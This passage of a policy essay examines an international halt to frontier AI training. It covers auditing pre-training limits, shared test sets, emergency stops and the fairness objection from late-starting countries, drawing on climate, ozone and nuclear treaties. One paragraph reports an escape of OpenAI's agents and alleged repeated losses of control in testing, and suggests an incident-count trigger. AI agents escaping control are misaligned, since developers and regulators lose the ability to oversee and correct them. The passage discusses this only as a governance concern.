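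Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model further to bring out any hidden abilities. Auditors would easily catch the missing Z, but a company could make subtler changes whose purpose is hard to judge. The agreement could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that if auditors can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, the halt applies until they can.

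Each company measures its loss on its own private code, so their numbers are not comparable and rivals can't check them. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, since a model trained on the text would predict it too well. Washington and Beijing might each supply half of the text so that both could trust the test. The third party should also measure loss per character, because different models divide text into fragments of different lengths.

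Companies are most tempted to loosen a limit when they get close to it. The parties could let anyone tighten a limit at once but delay any loosening by a year. By then, the company that asked for it might no longer be the one to benefit. They would need an exception to the delay for rules that do harm, as China's stock-market circuit breaker did. A limit on finished models also lets companies save up better training methods for later, and these could be stolen in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would restrict research on training methods too, though they think a limit on models alone would be better than none.

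No list of indicators will cover every danger. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed a failure of control, and a trigger based on test scores would probably have missed it. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. A trigger could instead be based on the number of such incidents, but companies would have a reason not to report them, so the penalty for hiding one would have to be worse than the halt.

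The parties could let any one of them call a short emergency stop for a danger that no indicator covers. A party might fake an alarm to slow its rivals, but the rules can make that unattractive. The caller would have to stop first, could use the power only once a year, and would have 14 days to convince an independent panel that the danger was real. If the panel was not convinced, everyone else could restart at once and the caller would have to wait another 14 days.

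## Unequal starting points: the ladder-kicking charge and differentiated duties

An emergency stop that binds every developer on the same day would affect countries unequally. The United States and China would keep the models they had already trained, while countries without such models could no longer build them. Late starters call this kicking away the ladder, because the leaders forbid others to use the method by which they rose. The *ladder-kicking charge* is a version of the lock-in charge, but it concerns fairness more than motive, so it can be right even if the leaders are sincere and the danger is real. Environmental treaties have tried to answer it with *differentiated duties*, which are obligations under one agreement that vary with a party's wealth, past conduct or stage of development.

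### From tariffs to carbon

In *National System of Political Economy* (1841), the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of preaching free trade only after tariffs and shipping laws had made its own industry strong. He compared Britain to a climber who reaches the top and kicks away the ladder so that nobody can follow.

The Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002), in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, applied the image to rich countries in general. He argued that they press poor countries to open their markets, although Britain and the United States grew rich behind high tariffs. The economist Douglas Irwin (2004), reviewing the book, objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded. Others may have had the same tariffs and stayed poor, in which case tariffs were not what made the successful countries rich.

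The ladder image fits climate change better, because coal and oil plainly powered the rich countries' growth. In 2015 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the lifestyles of a few must not crowd out people "still on the first steps of the development ladder". Chinese negotiators distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, complained in 2021 that Western pressure to give up fossil fuels would keep Africans poor.

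### Kyoto and Paris

Members of the 1992 UN climate convention accepted much of this argument. They agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. All countries share the duty, but those that did more to cause the problem, or can afford more, have to do more.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 applied the principle by setting binding targets for rich countries and the former Soviet bloc but none for China, India and other developing countries. The targets averaged about 5 percent below 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. The US Senate had already opposed this design on 25 July 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against signing any treaty that bound rich countries without also setting new commitments for developing ones in the same period. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol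 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets, though some bought credits to do so and the collapse of Soviet industry accounted for much of the reduction. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, and China's roughly quadrupled. The Senate had been right that China would outgrow its exemption. The exemption was fair when negotiators agreed to it in 1997, because China was much poorer than the United States and had emitted far less, but they included no rule to end it as China grew.

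Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target and is expected to submit a new one every five years. American negotiators insisted on wording that rich countries "should", rather than "shall", lead with emissions cuts across their whole economies, because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval. Nearly every country joined, but the pledges are too weak. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C even if countries kept them all. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

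Rich countries were also slow to pay. In 2009 they promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020, but according to the OECD they didn't reach that sum until 2022. When they promised $300 billion a year by 2035, India's delegate called the figure an "optical illusion".

### The EU's carbon border charge

The dispute has since moved to trade. Since 1 January 2026, the European Union has put a carbon charge on imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. At a carbon price of €75 a tonne, a tonne of steel whose production caused two tonnes of emissions would eventually cost an extra €150, less any carbon price its maker had paid at home. The EU's own producers pay for their emissions, and the EU argues that without the charge factories would move to countries with looser rules.

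India and China reply that the charge imposes European climate policy on poorer countries and protects European steelmakers. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called it "unilateral" and "arbitrary". India won no exemption when it concluded trade talks with the EU in January 2026.

The EU's carbon border charge treats a tonne of carbon alike wherever it comes from. That is sensible if the aim is to cut emissions, but critics can fairly object that the poorest exporters pay the same rate as rich ones and that the money goes to Europe. The EU could test its sincerity cheaply by spending the revenue from poor countries' goods on cleaner factories there.

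### Why the Montreal Protocol did better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans at first suspected the United States of using an environmental scare to sell substitutes that American companies had secretly developed.

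The treaty gave late starters three reasons to join:

- **Time.** Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay each control by ten years. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for almost all uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.
- **Money.** China and India held out for help with the cost. In 1990 rich countries created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if the two joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.
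- **Trade.** Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out lost both suppliers and customers.

Every country in the UN eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

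The Montreal Protocol had an easier task than the Kyoto Protocol because a few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels ran the whole economy. The United States, the leading power, also had more to gain from Montreal. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates that Montreal would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, while Kyoto would bring it benefits of $12 billion at a cost of $325 billion.

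But the terms mattered too, since Montreal's grace period had an end date, unlike Kyoto's exemption. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27, although it let China and India start later than the United States. American senators will therefore accept differentiated duties under some conditions. In the same debate they voted 96 to 0 that China should no longer count as a developing country.

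Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons. They cite the reductions as proof that they are keeping their side of the agreement, which many other members dispute because of the weapons that remain. India never signed, and one of its leading politicians, Jaswant Singh, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

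| Agreement | Terms for late starters | Payment | Cost of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | No targets, no end date | Credits for clean projects | None | Members met targets, world emissions rose |
| Paris | Self-set targets | $100 billion a year, two years late | None | Nearly universal, pledges too weak |
| Montreal | Ten-year delay | Fund for the cost of switching | Lost trade | About 99% phased out |
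| Non-proliferation | Permanent ban on weapons | Civil nuclear technology | Restricted nuclear trade | Few new nuclear powers, disarmament disputed |

### What developing countries ask for in AI

A halt with identical rules for every country could provoke the same complaint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations but allow continued use of existing AI. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many operations, so China could keep using R1, but Brazil could not train a model on the same scale.

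Two days after Amodei's September essay, the Indian columnist Mithun MK (2026) published *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. The column supports a temporary, verifiable pause but warns that a pause without wider access to AI "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". It accuses both American and Chinese companies of having a lead to protect. China can present itself as a latecomer in climate talks, but it is one of the leaders in AI.

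Other groups want to apply the climate principle directly. In a May 2026 submission to UN talks, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to make common but differentiated responsibilities a "ground norm" for AI. The Forum is a coalition of 45 civil-society organisations, according to CADE, a project that follows digital policy. In July the Forum and a second coalition issued a joint statement calling for global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and for a shared computing facility for those countries' researchers. CIPESA (2026), an African technology-policy group, published the statement. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, also calls for a Global Fund on AI and mandatory technology transfer in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

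These requests are mostly about money, skills and control over data, and none of the three includes extra time to train frontier models, which few developing countries could use. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that even India is not yet pushing the frontier and that wider adoption of AI is its more immediate concern. David Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that indebted governments have little money for costly AI industries but can still benefit by adopting the technology. A halt at the frontier would therefore do most of them little harm at first, and the leaders could meet many of their demands without exempting anyone from it.

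The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) comes closer to the question of a halt. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, led the work for the Beijing-based organisation. They propose that a country's duties should depend on its development and technical capacity, while leading developers are responsible for assessing and governing frontier models. In an emergency, countries would jointly suspend hazardous research. But they warn that a regulatory gap in any one country could endanger the whole world, which is a reason not to give late starters lighter rules on dangerous training.

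### The price of joining a halt

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that leading countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. Leading countries could reserve these benefits for countries that follow safety rules. A country might then gain more from its share than from a risky attempt to win the AI race.

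Resources such as chips and training methods are the most dangerous things to share during a halt, because they could help a country break it. Dennis and colleagues note that in some models of competition, racing increases if shared technology brings a laggard close enough to win. Sharing access to a finished AI model carries less of this risk, though a recipient could still copy some of its abilities through distillation.

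A country that closes its own AI programme in return for access has to worry that the provider will cut it off, leaving it worse off than if it had never agreed. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models shows that this fear is realistic. Leaders could instead hand over the weights of older, well-tested models. The recipient would then keep its access because leaders could not take the weights back, but for the same reason they would have to be sure the tests had not missed a danger.

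Money is the simplest benefit to share. The Montreal Protocol's fund costs its donors about $320 million a year, half a percent of Anthropic's annualised sales in August 2026. An AI fund would have to be much larger, because a single big data centre costs billions. Its donors could make their promise more credible by paying several years in advance and giving recipients half the votes, the share they hold on the committee that runs the Montreal fund.

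Some proposals also copy Montreal's trade limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues to use trade as an incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting only states with certified regulation import advanced chips. Such limits could work because few factories make these chips. But to China, a chip restriction looks like the containment it already faces. The offer would be fairer if China could buy monitored chips for permitted uses as soon as it joined, on the same terms as everyone else.

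Money would not win China's consent, just as it did not settle the disputes over reactors. China would be giving up a chance to lead, so it would want a share of the decisions. Scher and colleagues propose putting both the United States and China on the council that governs the halt. That might satisfy Beijing, but it would confirm MK's fear that the two leading countries will decide for everyone else.

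### Whether a grace period would defeat an emergency halt

Warming depends on total emissions over time, so allowing a late starter extra years to emit does limited harm. India emits about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The UN's climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, so ten more years at India's present rate would add about 0.014°C. Other countries could make up for that with slightly larger cuts.

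With AI, a single training run might cause a disaster, and restraint elsewhere would not make up for it. A late starter could also reach the danger quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside an agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to match the leaders' largest permitted run. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A grace period the length of Montreal's would be about thirty times that.

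A defender of grace periods could answer that fewer dangerous runs are better than many, but the reduction helps little if each run is very likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose first that each run above the limit has an independent 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Without a halt, leaders carry out ten such runs and late starters four, for a total risk of 51 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>). If only the leaders stop, the risk falls to 19 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>), a large improvement that would justify a partial halt if nothing better were possible. But people call for an emergency halt when they think the next step is far more dangerous than that. If each run has a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, the late starters' four runs make it almost certain even if the leaders stop.

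In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett calls problems of this kind *weakest-link* problems because the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox is one of his examples. A single infected country could have spread the disease again, so no country could have a ten-year exemption from eradicating it. But countries paid different amounts toward the campaign, which cost about $300 million, with about a third coming from foreign donors. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

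An emergency halt to AI could likewise differentiate between countries in several ways, provided that the ban on dangerous training applied to all of them from the first day:

- **Costs.** Leading countries could pay for inspections, monitoring devices and losses in poorer ones.
- **Paperwork.** Small developers could have years to meet reporting rules for systems far below the limit.
- **Access.** Countries that join could use safe models that they did not build.
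- **Training below the limit.** Leaders could stop first, while others continue up to a level known to be safe.

Pledges that countries set for themselves, as under the Paris Agreement, would fail because the danger would depend on the country with the weakest pledge. Giving any country, however poor, a later deadline to stop training above the limit would also fail.

Letting others train up to the limit is the concession most likely to satisfy China. It would confirm the American charge that a halt helps rivals catch up, but the extra training runs would not produce any system more capable than those that already exist. If the leaders' existing models are the danger, the limit has to be lower, and the leaders have to take those models out of service. That would also weaken the ladder-kicking charge, because the leaders would no longer be running models that others are forbidden to build.

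A limit on computing power would not stay safe for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would have at the start. They would therefore also restrict research on training methods, and those restrictions too would have to cover every country.

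Late starters could instead get their extra time at the end of the halt. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for raising the limit in steps. Once the organisation judged training at the old frontier safe, countries that had never reached that level could train up to it first, with help from the fund. The leaders would wait a stated time before going beyond it. They would lose some of their advantage, but only after researchers had learned how to control the systems the newcomers were about to build.
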